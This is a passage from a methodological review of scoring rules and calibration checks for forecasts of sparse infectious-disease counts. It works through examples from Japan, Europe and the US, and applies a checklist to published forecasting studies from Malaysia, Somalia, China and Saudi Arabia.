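The plain negative binomial model ranks last on the RPS, just behind the Poisson. The Poisson ranks last by a wide margin on the logarithmic score and the DSS, and its worst logarithmic score was 8.51, compared with about 4 for every other model. The RPS alone would not have shown how badly the Poisson model sometimes failed.

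### Four diseases in Japan

Huang's November 2026 study is a more demanding test because it compares a new neural network with strong competitors on 677 weeks of data for each disease. The network produces the mean and size parameter of a negative binomial distribution for each prefecture and week. Huang developed it on the syphilis data, after an early version lost to a competing network, and tested earlier versions on EHEC and legionellosis. Huang kept only amebiasis back to test the final version, choosing the disease by a fixed rule and writing down the full procedure before fitting any model to its data. The forecasts use finalized counts, so they don't reproduce the reporting delays of real-time forecasting.

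This table shows the mean WIS over horizons of one to four weeks. The transformers and DeepAR are neural networks, and each one's score is averaged over three training runs. The regression is a negative binomial model that uses the season and recent counts in the prefecture, its neighbours and the country. The last row is calculated from the mean counts, because the mean WIS of "always 0" equals the mean count.

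| | Syphilis | EHEC | Legionellosis | Amebiasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's network | 0.5032 | 0.5936 | 0.2858 | 0.1476 |
| Transformers | 0.5073 | 0.5996 | 0.2877 | 0.1490 |
| Regression | 0.5291 | 0.6034 | 0.2879 | 0.1491 |
| DeepAR | 0.5565 | 0.6237 | 0.3150 | 0.1615 |
| Persistence | 0.6900 | 0.8885 | 0.3975 | 0.2128 |
| "Always 0" | 2.75 | 1.51 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

"Always 0" was the best constant forecast by MAE for three of these diseases, but it ranks last by WIS for all four. For amebiasis, its WIS is more than twice that of Huang's network.

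The network beats persistence by 27% on syphilis, 31% on amebiasis and 33% on EHEC. The regression achieves most of this gain. On amebiasis it scores 30% better than persistence, so the network adds about one percentage point. The network beats the regression by a substantial margin, 4.9%, only on syphilis. Huang also ran a Bayesian model with an explicit term for extra zeros, but only on syphilis because it needs so much computation. It scored 0.5246, between the regression and the transformers.

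The gap between the two best models is even smaller. Huang tested whether it could be due to chance by resampling the weekly score differences in blocks of eight weeks, which preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring weeks.

| | Transformers minus Huang's network | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 0.0040 | −0.0032 to 0.0106 |
| EHEC | 0.0061 | −0.0008 to 0.0126 |
| Legionellosis | 0.0018 | −0.0007 to 0.0043 |
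| Amebiasis | 0.0014 | 0.0006 to 0.0021 |

Only the amebiasis interval excludes zero. Amebiasis was also the disease held back for the final test, so this is fair evidence of a real but small advantage of 0.9%. On legionellosis, increasing the number of transformer training runs from three to six reduced the gap to 0.0005, and an earlier, simpler version of Huang's network scored 0.2841, slightly better than the final one. Huang also ran the competing networks with default settings, so tuning them might close the rest of the gap. Huang does not claim that the network is better in general, and a health department could reasonably choose the regression because it is simpler.

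### Large places and the logarithmic scale

Because the WIS is in units of cases, places with many cases dominate its average. In the EHEC results, Huang's network beats the transformers by 0.0116 in the third of prefectures with the most cases and by 0.0075 in the middle third, but loses by 0.0008 in the third with the fewest. The overall advantage of 0.0061 is therefore almost no guide to how the models compare in the small prefectures.

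Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the observed count before scoring. For large counts, the error then approximates a relative error, and it also measures how well the forecast captured the epidemic's growth rate. Suppose 10 cases become 40 in two weeks. Forecasts of 20 and 80 misjudge the weekly growth rate by the same amount in opposite directions, but the first is off by 20 cases and the second by 40. On the logarithmic scale the two errors are equal in size, as they are with Tofallis's log ratio.

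Because the log of zero is undefined, the usual transformation is log(count + 1). The table shows how this shifts the weight between the city with 100 cases a week and the town with 1. It gives the expected CRPS of a forecaster who knows the Poisson distribution of counts in each place exactly.

| Scale | City | Town | Town's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5.64 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Square root | 0.28 | 0.34 | 55% |
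| log(count + 1) | 0.056 | 0.27 | 83% |

Taking the logarithm of the counts balances the influence of large and small places on the score when the standard deviation of the counts grows in proportion to their mean. This was nearly true of the European COVID-19 forecasts that Bosse, Abbott and colleagues examined. The standard deviation of Poisson counts grows more slowly than their mean, so the logarithm makes towns dominate the score instead of cities, and the square root is the better choice. Amebiasis counts are close to Poisson, with a variance only 1.2 times their mean.

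A score on log(count + 1) also cannot be read as a relative error when counts are sparse, because the difference between 0 and 1 case is as large on that scale as the difference between 99 and 199. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues suggest that adding a constant makes little difference once the count is more than five times the constant, but most sparse series rarely go above five. Adding 10 instead of 1 would reduce the difference between 0 and 1 case from 0.69 to 0.10. They recommend plotting the scores by location for several constants to see which places each choice favours.

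In their European data, seven models forecast cases and deaths in 32 countries. The combined forecast of all teams ranked first on both scales, but other rankings changed noticeably. Models lost most by overshooting after a peak on the ordinary scale, while missing an upswing from low numbers counted for more on the logarithmic scale. The baseline model did worse on the logarithmic scale because its intervals often included zero, which makes an interval very wide in relative terms. A sensible forecast for a sparse series nearly always includes zero, so it would face the same penalty.

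Which scale to use depends on the purpose. Bracher and colleagues consider the extra weight on large places desirable, since most of the illness is there. A department that wants early warning in quiet districts has good reason to use a transformed scale as well. Any transformation has to come before the scoring. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS values instead makes the score improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues it favoured a forecast about 10% too narrow.

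### Relative WIS

A mean WIS of 0.15 can be judged only by comparison, so many studies report a relative WIS. The term refers to two different calculations. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) divides each forecast's WIS by the WIS of a random walk, a model that assumes no trend, for the same target and horizon.

Averaging such ratios can mislead, as it can with relative MAE. Suppose the baseline's penalty is 0.1 in a quiet week and 8 in an outbreak week, and a model's penalties are 0.2 and 4. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse than the baseline even though its total penalty is 48% lower.

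The forecast hubs use the other calculation, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes. For every pair of models, the evaluator divides one model's mean WIS by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made. A model's relative WIS is the geometric mean of its ratios, often divided by the baseline's geometric mean so that the baseline scores 1. Adiga and colleagues report this version, with a standard time-series model as the baseline.

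Comparing only shared forecasts is fairer when teams skip some weeks or places. But if every team forecasts everything, the ranking is the same as with the plain mean WIS, so large places dominate it just as much. If teams skip a lot, two models can be ranked against each other even though one forecast only cities and the other only towns, so the same paper advises leaving out models that made fewer than half of the forecasts.

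Bosse, Abbott and colleagues point out that dividing by a baseline's score also makes the measure improper in the strict sense, though they regard the practice as largely unproblematic. For sparse counts, it is safer to add up the scores within each group of similar-sized places before dividing, and to print the baseline's mean WIS next to the ratio.

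## How can one check the stated chances of no cases and of an outbreak?

A forecast can get the chance of an outbreak badly wrong and still have a good average score. Suppose a district has a 90% chance of no cases next week, a 9% chance of one case and a 1% chance of an outbreak of ten. A forecaster who reports exactly these chances has an expected ranked probability score (RPS) of 0.179. A second forecaster treats outbreaks as impossible and adds their 1% to the chance of no cases, which worsens the score only to 0.180. A third gives 85% for no cases and 14% for one case, and scores 0.182. The second and third scores are 0.6% and 1.4% worse than the first, and the gap between the two best models in Huang's comparison is about as small. To find such errors, one has to compare the stated probabilities with how often the events occurred.

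### The share of weeks without cases

The simplest check is to compare the average stated probability of no cases with the share of weeks that had none. In the twelve-week example, the Poisson forecast gives a 37% chance of no cases each week, so the expected number of weeks without cases is 4.4. The negative binomial forecast gives a 64% chance, or 7.7 expected weeks, and the district had eight. Twelve weeks is a short test, but if the Poisson forecast were right and the weeks were independent, eight or more weeks without cases would occur only about 3% of the time.

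When the probabilities change from week to week, simulation can show how large a gap chance alone would produce. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026), a study of reported violence against women and girls in Medellín, generated 500 datasets from its fitted model and compared their counts with the real counts. The same comparison works for any count. For this, topmodels' *graphical evaluation methodology* recommends a rootogram, which plots observed and expected frequencies on a square-root scale so that rare counts stay visible.

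The average stated chance can be correct even when the individual forecasts are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. If half the districts have no cases in 90% of weeks and the other half in 10%, a forecaster who states a 50% chance everywhere is right on average. The evaluator should therefore also group the forecasts by stated probability and check each group. Huang did this for syphilis with ten groups. The stated chances were within a percentage point of the observed share overall, and they also agreed with it across the groups.

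### Interval coverage

Coverage is the share of observed counts that fall inside a prediction interval. A central 50% interval runs from the 25% to the 75% quantile, so for a continuous quantity it should contain half the observations. In their guide to the scoringutils package, Bosse and colleagues explain that coverage below the expected share means the forecaster is overconfident, and coverage above it means the intervals are too wide.

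For sparse counts, however, coverage is high even when the forecast is exactly right. If counts follow a Poisson distribution with the amebiasis mean of 0.34, the 25% quantile is 0 and the 75% quantile is 1. The "50%" interval therefore runs from 0 to 1 and contains 95% of the counts, and zero alone accounts for 71%.

It is fairer to compare the observed coverage with the probability that the forecast assigned to its interval. The table shows both for Huang's one-week-ahead forecasts of single prefectures.

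| | Syphilis | EHEC | Legionellosis | Amebiasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval, stated probability | 79.1% | 80.2% | 83.8% | 88.2% |
| 50% interval, observed coverage | 78.1% | 82.9% | 82.4% | 87.7% |
| 95% interval, stated probability | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| 95% interval, observed coverage | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The 50% intervals for amebiasis contained the observed count as often as the forecasts implied, to within a percentage point, although they look far too wide when compared with the nominal 50%. The 95% intervals for legionellosis look cautious because counts fell outside them only 1.8% of the time, compared with a nominal 5%. But the forecasts implied 1.2%, so misses were about 1.5 times as frequent as they should have been.

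*Bayesian Multiresolution Modeling Of Georeferenced Data* (2020) offers another solution, "fuzzy" coverage, which counts values at the edge of an interval as partly covered. In the Poisson example, a zero would count as 65% covered and a single case as 16%. The expected coverage is then exactly 50%, so observed coverage can again be compared with the nominal level.

A forecast can easily pass a test of coverage alone. The "always 0" forecast has an interval from 0 to 0 at every level. That interval covers 78% of the amebiasis counts, so it passes as a 50% interval. For measles in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, where 93% of periods had no cases, it would pass as a 90% interval while missing every outbreak.

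### Coverage of national totals

Intervals that reach their nominal coverage for single prefectures can still fall short of it for the national total. Over all horizons, Huang's intervals for single prefectures reached at least their nominal coverage for all four diseases. But the one-week-ahead 95% intervals for the national total covered only 83% of weeks for syphilis, 86% for EHEC, 81% for legionellosis and 92% for amebiasis.

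The model assumes that, given past counts, the prefectures' counts in any one week are independent. High counts in some prefectures then mostly offset low counts in others, so the predicted range for the national total is narrow. The assumption fails when something moves many prefectures' counts in the same direction in the same week, as holidays do for syphilis by reducing notifications everywhere at once. The predicted range contained the national total in 41% of the 63 weeks with New Year, Golden Week or Obon holidays and in 87% of the other weeks.

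Holidays made no such difference for legionellosis, which had the worst coverage. There the problem was a weak correlation between prefectures. If $N$ prefectures have forecast errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the total error is

$$N\sigma^2\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

Huang measured average correlations of 0.009 to 0.029. Correlations this small hardly matter for any two prefectures, but across all 1,081 pairs of the 47 prefectures, they multiply the variance by 1.4 to 2.3. If the errors were normally distributed, a variance 2.3 times the stated one would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 80%.

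Huang then widened the national intervals according to the size of earlier national errors. The new intervals were 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide and covered 92% to 96% of weeks. A ministry that plans for the national total should check its coverage separately, because good results for each prefecture don't rule out this problem.

### The probability integral transform for counts

Checking an interval tests only two quantiles of the forecast distribution. One can check the whole distribution with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability, calculated for each observation, of a value less than or equal to the one observed. If the forecasts of a continuous quantity are right, 10% of the PIT values fall below 0.1, 20% below 0.2 and so on, so their histogram is flat.

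Counts need an adjustment because the cumulative probability rises in jumps. Under the negative binomial forecast, every week without cases gets the value 0.64, the lowest possible. In *Predictive model assessment for count data* (2009), Czado, Gneiting and Held solve this by spreading each observation of $y$ cases evenly over its jump, from the probability of at most $y-1$ cases to the probability of at most $y$. Paul and Meyer wrote an implementation for the R package surveillance.

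For the negative binomial forecast, a week with no cases is spread from 0 to 0.64, a week with one case from 0.64 to 0.79, and so on. With four equal bins between 0 and 1, each bin should hold about three of the twelve weeks if the forecast is correct.

| PIT value | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5.4 weeks | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Negative binomial | 3.1 weeks | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

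The negative binomial histogram is nearly flat. The Poisson histogram is higher on the left because the forecast underestimated the number of weeks without cases. In general, a U shape means the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of flatness in most cases, because PIT values from neighbouring periods are often correlated.

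Some evaluators instead pick a random point within each jump. Huang did this for syphilis, and the cumulative distribution of the results stayed within 0.011 of the ideal one. Spreading the observation has the advantage of giving the same histogram every time.

A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecaster who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to lean too high or too low. The two biases cancel out and the histogram is flat. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution every week can also get a flat histogram without distinguishing a dangerous week from a safe one. Held and Meyer therefore quote the principle that forecasts should be as sharp (concentrated) as calibration allows.

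The histogram is also poor at showing errors in the stated chance of an outbreak when data are sparse. If the chance of no cases is 78% every week, the quiet weeks fill the lowest 78% of the range evenly. An outbreak with a stated chance of 1% falls in the top 1%, which is only a tenth of the last bar's width in a ten-bar histogram. That bar's height would hardly change even if the stated chance were wrong by a factor of three.

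### The chance of at least k cases

A health department that would act on five cases needs to know whether the stated chance of five or more is right. The evaluator can use the Brier score for this yes-or-no event. The table shows the score at three thresholds in the twelve-week example.

| | At least 1 case | At least 2 cases | At least 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weeks | 33% | 17% | 8% |
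| Stated chance, Poisson | 63% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Stated chance, negative binomial | 36% | 21% | 6% |
| Brier score, "always 0" | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Brier score, Poisson | 0.311 | 0.148 | 0.083 |
| Brier score, negative binomial | 0.223 | 0.141 | 0.077 |

For at least five cases, the negative binomial score is $(11\times0.061^2+0.939^2)/12=0.077$. This is only 7% better than the Poisson score, although the negative binomial forecast gives such a week about 17 times the chance that the Poisson forecast does. At this threshold, the Poisson forecast scores almost the same as "always 0", which gives such a week a chance of zero.

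The Brier score distinguishes poorly between forecasts of rare events because stating $q$ when the true chance is $p$ adds only $(p-q)^2$ to the expected score. For example, if amebiasis counts followed a negative binomial distribution, a Poisson forecast with the same mean would have a Brier score only 0.4% worse than the correct forecast's for the event of five or more cases. Comparing the sum of the stated probabilities with the number of events would reveal the error, since the Poisson forecast would expect one such count over the whole panel and about 140 would occur. An evaluator should therefore report both totals beside the Brier score.

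### Why scoring only the outbreaks rewards exaggeration

Scoring only the weeks in which an outbreak occurred ignores false alarms, although it stops quiet weeks from dominating the average. Predicting eight cases every week would therefore earn a perfect score in the twelve-week example. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it with simulated data. One forecaster knew the true distribution on each occasion. An "extremist" knew it too but added 2.5 to every forecast, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

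| | Forecaster with the true distribution | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all outcomes | 0.64 | 2.51 |
| Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| CRPS, all outcomes | 0.46 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores far worse than the honest forecaster overall but better on the top 5% of outcomes, even under a proper score. Outcomes usually reach the top 5% partly through bad luck that no forecaster could have foreseen, so an honest forecast tends to be too low for those cases.

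Scoring forecasts only on certain outcomes changes which forecast scores best. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by reporting probabilities proportional to $w(y)$ times the true ones. When only outbreaks count, the forecaster does best by giving every other outcome a probability of zero. For the district at the start of this section, that means stating a 100% chance of ten cases when the true chance is 1%. This problem is smaller when outcomes are highly predictable, but outbreaks of rare diseases seldom are.

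Lerch and colleagues see no such problem when the selection is based on the forecast. An evaluator can safely examine all weeks for which a model gave an outbreak a chance above 10%, because that selection uses only information the forecaster had. Those weeks also include the false alarms.

### Threshold-weighted scores

To emphasize outbreaks without encouraging exaggeration, an evaluator can keep every week and limit which questions count. The RPS adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold, and its threshold-weighted version keeps only those from $r$ cases upwards:

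$$\text{twRPS}=\sum_{k=r-1}^{\infty}\big(F(k)-\mathbf 1(y\le k)\big)^2,$$

with the same notation as for the RPS. A quiet week still contributes, because a forecaster who gave a high chance of an outbreak that week was wrong. The next table uses a threshold of five cases and includes the forecaster who always predicts eight.

| | "Always 0" | Poisson | Negative binomial | "Always 8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
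| RPS, week 12 only | 8.00 | 6.48 | 6.32 | 0 |
| Threshold-weighted RPS, all weeks | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 3.667 |

"Always 8" scores perfectly when only the outbreak week is counted, but it is by far the worst forecast when the other weeks are included. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the threshold-weighted CRPS likewise ranked the true distribution first, with a score of 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. They saw no obvious remedy for point forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one.

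The weighted score is mainly useful for answering the department's question about outbreaks. With a sharp threshold, it ignores everything below that threshold, so it should accompany the ordinary score. It also doesn't necessarily make real differences easier to detect. When Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, tests based on the unweighted logarithmic score were often at least as powerful as tests based on weighted scores. The weighted score discards evidence from ordinary weeks that also helps distinguish two distributions.

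*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper score, weighted or not, can guarantee that the extreme tail is right. Suppose a forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a much heavier-tailed one, giving the second a weight of one thousandth. The expected RPS rises by only a millionth of the squared distance between the two distributions, yet nearly all the stated probability of enormous counts now comes from the heavier-tailed one. Allen and colleagues show that combining several scores doesn't help. A district's population limits its counts, so the mathematical extreme matters less here, but a wrong outbreak probability still worsens the expected score less when the outbreak is rarer.

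Allen and colleagues propose two checks above a high threshold. The first divides the number of counts that exceeded the threshold by the number the forecasts implied, and the ratio should be near 1. The second tests whether the sizes of those counts match the forecast, given that the threshold was exceeded. Both checks are necessary. For example, a forecaster who states ten times the true chance of every large count still passes the size check, because the relative chances of the different sizes are right.

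It is best to show the two results separately, because forecast errors can partly cancel on a combined plot. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) gives an example in which large values occurred only 82% as often as forecast and the forecast sizes were also too large, yet the forecast looked reasonable on a plot that combined the two checks. With sparse infection data there may be only a few large counts to check, so neither result will be precise.

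### Scoring forecasts by unmet need

A forecast may also matter because it determines where a limited supply goes. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, score a forecast by the shortage that would result from relying on it. The evaluator divides $K$ units among the places so as to minimize the expected unmet need according to the forecast. Once the real needs $y_i$ are known, the score is

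$$\sum_i\max(0,y_i-x_i)-\max\Big(0,\sum_i y_i-K\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the amount sent to place $i$. The second term is the shortage that even perfect foresight couldn't have prevented, so a score of zero is the best possible.

If the supply is divisible, the best allocation makes the chance of running out equal everywhere. With whole doses, each dose should go to the place most likely to need another. Suppose two districts share eight doses, and the first has the Poisson forecast above and the second the negative binomial. Both expect one case, but the second forecast has a heavier tail. The second district's fifth dose has a 6% chance of being needed and the first district's fourth dose only 2%, so the first district gets three doses and the second gets five. If one person then falls ill in the first district and eight in the second, three go untreated. Perfect foresight would have left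 one untreated, and the allocation score is the difference, 2. An equal split, based on the means alone, would score 3.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states during the Omicron wave of 2021–22, assuming a supply of 15,000 units. Over 13 weeks, the forecast hub's main ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts, had the best average score, 389. Dividing the supply by population, without any forecast, came second with 464, ahead of every individual team's model.

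The ranking by allocation score was broadly similar to that by WIS, with notable exceptions. For 3 January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but it had the best allocation score because it better captured which states would need more than others. Doubling every forecast can leave the allocation unchanged, so the score gives little information about whether the overall level is right. The score also tends to be small when supplies are either plentiful or far below what is needed, since the division then matters less.

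The study illustrates the method rather than fairly comparing the teams. The teams had submitted 23 quantiles without knowing about this score, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution, which makes the score improper when applied afterwards. A hub could avoid this by announcing the rule in advance and asking teams to submit their allocations. The method also assumes that the supply treats people who are already ill, so it would suit hospital beds or antitoxin, but not vaccines, which change the number of cases the forecast is meant to predict.

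## How can a reader test a published claim of high accuracy?

A reader can check forecast probabilities only if the researchers publish them, but many papers report only a MAPE, an RMSE or an R² for point forecasts. Eight questions help to interpret those figures. Their order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, if a study forecast cumulative totals, a high R² means little, however long the test was.

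| Question | What a missing answer could conceal |
|---|---|
| 1. Are the forecasts of new cases or of totals? | A total or moving average that changes so slowly that repeating its last value scores well |
| 2. How many counts were zero, and what happened to them? | Weeks left out of the score, or an arbitrary constant in the denominator |
| 3. How far ahead were the forecasts, and did each use the latest true count? | One-day forecasts that look like a single forecast for a whole month |
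| 4. How long was the test? | A handful of counts, or one outbreak that decided the result |
| 5. Which R² is it? | A squared correlation, or the fit to the training data |
| 6. What did a simple baseline score? | A result that repeating the last count would have matched |
| 7. How do the results vary by place and season? | Accuracy only in large places or only at the peak |
| 8. How uncertain are the forecasts and the ranking? | Intervals too wide to use, or a lead that is due to chance |

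A model may still be good if the paper leaves a question unanswered. The researchers may have run the check without reporting it, and a reader can often work out the answer from other figures in the paper.

Five recent papers can serve as test cases, and the table shows the test results for each paper's preferred model. *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting* (Mahmud, Noor and colleagues, 2025) covers Malaysia. *Epidemiological Characteristics and Incidence Trends of Hemorrhagic Fever With Renal Syndrome* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes forecasts of this rodent-borne infection in the Chinese province of Shandong. *A hybrid STL–LightGBM framework with probabilistic forecasting for Influenza A incidence* (Alahmadi, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) covers Saudi Arabia. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* covers Anhui, another Chinese province,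 and *Comparative Performance of Mechanistic, Statistical, and Hybrid Models of Forecasting Dengue Fever* covers Somalia.

| | Counts | Test data | MAPE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, COVID-19 | Daily | 39 days | 6.4% | 0.31 |
| Somalia, dengue | Yearly | 5 years | 6.5% | Not reported |
| Anhui, influenza | Weekly | September 2024 to May 2025 | 32.5% | 0.94 |
| Shandong, hemorrhagic fever | Monthly | 12 months | 34.6% | Not reported |
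| Saudi Arabia, influenza A | Monthly | 6 months | Not reported | 0.83 |

Answering the eight questions leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from comparing MAPE values, which make the Malaysian and Somali forecasts look about five times as accurate as those for Anhui and Shandong.

### New cases, zeros and the latest count

Mahmud and colleagues compared ARIMA, an LSTM neural network, and a hybrid in which the LSTM predicts ARIMA's errors. Their target was daily new cases, although they call it "active cases", which usually means everyone who is currently ill. Malaysia had 248,673 active cases and 19,733 new ones on 8 September 2021, according to a health ministry press release, *Situasi Semasa Jangkitan Penyakit Coronavirus 2019 (COVID-19) di Malaysia* (Kementerian Kesihatan Malaysia, 2021). The paper's counts for the following week are between about 15,700 and 19,600, which fits new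 cases. Daily new cases are harder to forecast than active cases, which change slowly.

Zeros caused no problems in these tests. The lowest yearly count in the Somali study is 6,188, so its warning that MAPE can mislead when counts are near zero does not apply to its own data. The Saudi series has 12 months without influenza A, but they fell during the pandemic restrictions of 2020–21, well before the test period. Alahmadi and colleagues also avoided MAPE's problem with zeros by reporting MAE, RMSE and R² instead.

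The forecast horizon is harder to establish. In the Anhui study, the previous week's count influenced the predictions more than any other input, which suggests that the test forecasts were made one week ahead using the latest true count. The study describes weather data only for 2016 to 2023, so it is unclear what temperature and wind data the model used in the 2024–25 test.

The same model also made a six-week forecast from a single date in May 2025. It predicted 1,162 cases for every week, and the actual counts were 1,247, 1,095, 1,057, 1,109, 1,101 and 908. The forecast had a MAPE of 10% and an R² of −0.58, compared with 32.5% and 0.94 for the test season. Its MAPE was much better and its R² much worse because the counts changed little in early summer.

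### Recovering the variance of the test data

A paper that reports both RMSE and R² also reveals how much the test counts varied. Rearranging the definition of R² gives

$$V=\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{1-R^2},$$

where $V$ is again the variance of the observed counts. For the Malaysian hybrid, with an RMSE of 1,581.63 and an R² of 0.3087, the standard deviation is 1,902 cases.

Mahmud and colleagues also report the RMSE divided by the mean count, 0.0783, so the mean was about 20,200. That is higher than any count they give for 12–18 September, the week in their charts, so the scores must cover their longer test period, 11 August to 18 September.

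The low MAPE and the low R² are compatible because counts stayed near one level during the test, with a standard deviation of only 9% of the mean. The test fell at the top of a wave, which peaked at 24,599 cases on 26 August, according to The Edge's *Malaysia's new Covid-19 cases fall to 55-day low of 14,954* (2021). For roughly normal data, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so predicting the mean of 20,200 every day would have given a MAPE of about 7.5%. The hybrid's MAPE of 6.4% is a modest improvement on that, and its R² of 0.31 also indicates a modest improvement.

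The formula also helps to check which R² a paper reports. If several models forecast the same counts, each model's RMSE and R² should give the same variance under the out-of-sample definition, but usually won't if the paper uses squared correlations. In the Anhui study, all four models give a standard deviation of about 8,500 cases a week, and in the Saudi study all three give about 283 cases a month. Both papers therefore appear to use the out-of-sample definition for their test results. Alahmadi and colleagues separately report an R² of 0.987 for the whole period, but that mostly measures fit to training data, and the R² for new months is 0.831.

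For Malaysia, the figures for ARIMA and the hybrid imply the same variance, but the LSTM's figures imply a mean of 19,924 and a standard deviation of 2,053, so its scores must cover different days. The LSTM needed ten days of counts as input, so the first ten test days were most likely used as input and not scored. Its RMSE is therefore not strictly comparable with the other two.

### Recovering R² for Somalia

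The Somali study reports no R², but its mean errors make up for that. If a forecast is the same every year, its errors vary exactly as much as the observed counts do, so

$$\text{RMSE}^2=V+(\text{mean error})^2.$$

The best single model, TBATS, forecasts 8,991 cases for every year from 2022 to 2030. If its forecast was also flat over the test years, its RMSE of 722.162 and mean error of 594.179 imply that the actual yearly counts had a standard deviation of 410 cases. Another model, ETS, has an RMSE of 794.998 and a mean error of 680.846, which imply the same standard deviation if its forecast was flat too. The two variances agree to about one part in 100,000, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless both forecasts were flat.

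With that variance, the preferred hybrid, an average of ARIMA and TBATS, has an R² of about −1.6. Its MAPE is only 6.5% because yearly cases varied by about 5% around a mean of roughly 8,300. The mean error equals the MAE, so all five errors were in the same direction, and the negative R² reflects this consistent bias.

The hybrid may still be useful. Nobody could have known the 2017–2021 mean in advance, and an error of 541 cases a year may be small enough for planning a budget. The hybrid's squared error is also 16% lower than that of the flat TBATS forecast. But that advantage is based on only five yearly counts, and the study acknowledges using only one split between training and test data.

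The claim that combining models helped is also uncertain. Each hybrid is a simple average of its components' forecasts, so its mean error is the average of their mean errors. TBATS has a mean error of 594 and the ARIMA–TBATS hybrid has 541, so the ARIMA component must have had 487. The hybrid of ARIMA and ETS implies the same number. But the study reports a mean error of 731 for ARIMA alone, so the hybrids seem to have used a different ARIMA forecast, which may have been more accurate than the hybrids.

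### From variance to skill

A reader can work out a model's skill most easily when the paper reports a baseline. For January to June 2025, Alahmadi and colleagues compared their model with a baseline that repeated the count from the same month a year earlier.

| | MAE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their hybrid model | 89.0 | 116.6 | 0.831 |
| Seasonal ARIMA with weather data | 194.1 | 219.2 | 0.402 |
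| Same month last year | 137.2 | 239.5 | 0.285 |

The hybrid shows substantial skill against last year's count, at 76% in squared error and 35% in absolute error. The gap between the two figures suggests that the baseline missed one or two months by a wide margin, and with only six test months, those misses could decide the result. The hybrid's scores in the table are for forecasts made one month ahead with the latest data, so the hybrid should also have been compared with last month's count. A reader could add that comparison because the data come from FluNet, the World Health Organization's public influenza database.

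Mahmud and colleagues report no simple baseline, but a reader can compute one from Malaysia's published daily case counts. Those counts match the recovered mean and standard deviation if the paper's dates are one day late. Repeating the previous day's count over the same 39 days gives an RMSE of about 1,770, so the hybrid's mean squared error is about 20% lower than this baseline's.

That comparison is fair only if the hybrid also used the previous day's true count, and the paper doesn't make this clear. If the researchers made all 39 forecasts at the start, the matching baseline repeats the last count before the test, 17,236. Its mean squared error is the variance of the test counts plus the squared distance from 17,236 to the test mean, which gives an RMSE of about 3,520. The hybrid's skill would then be 80%. So the same published scores could represent a small improvement or a large one,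 depending on the answer to the third question.

The 20% figure is more likely. The hybrid's ARIMA component differences the series four times, so a forecast issued once would follow a cubic curve. Over 39 days, that curve would probably miss the counts by much more than 8%, the error ARIMA had by itself.

The Anhui claim is harder to judge because the baseline is missing. The ensemble's R² of 0.94 gives a skill of 40% if repeating last week's count had an R² of 0.90, but −50% if it had an R² of 0.96. Either baseline value is plausible for a smooth influenza season. A reader could calculate the baseline from the weekly test counts, but the authors say ethical and legal restrictions prevent them from publishing the data.

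### Places, seasons and chance

A forecast can be good despite a high MAPE, and Shandong is probably an example. Duan and colleagues tested four models on the province's monthly cases in 2024. The best was Holt–Winters, a classical method that updates a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. It had an MAE of 6.43 cases, an RMSE of 7.56 and a MAPE of 34.6%. Shandong has just over 100 million people, so the year's rate of 0.45 per 100,000 means about 450 cases, or 38 a month. The MAE is therefore only 17% of the average monthly count, and the MAPE is twice as high because of the months with few cases.

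Over the full 15 years, 53% of cases occurred between October and December. If 2024 was similar, those months averaged about 79 cases each and the other months about 24. The monthly counts would then have a standard deviation of at least 24, and the Holt–Winters RMSE of 7.56 would correspond to an R² of roughly 0.9. If the counts were Poisson, even a forecaster who knew the exact risk each month would have an RMSE of about 6.1, which is not far below that of Holt–Winters.

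The season accounts for much of that R², so a seasonal baseline would still be useful. The average of earlier years would be too easy to beat, because the province had more than twice as many cases a year then. The count from the same month of 2023 would be a fairer baseline. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that having only 12 months of test data may make their comparison less robust.

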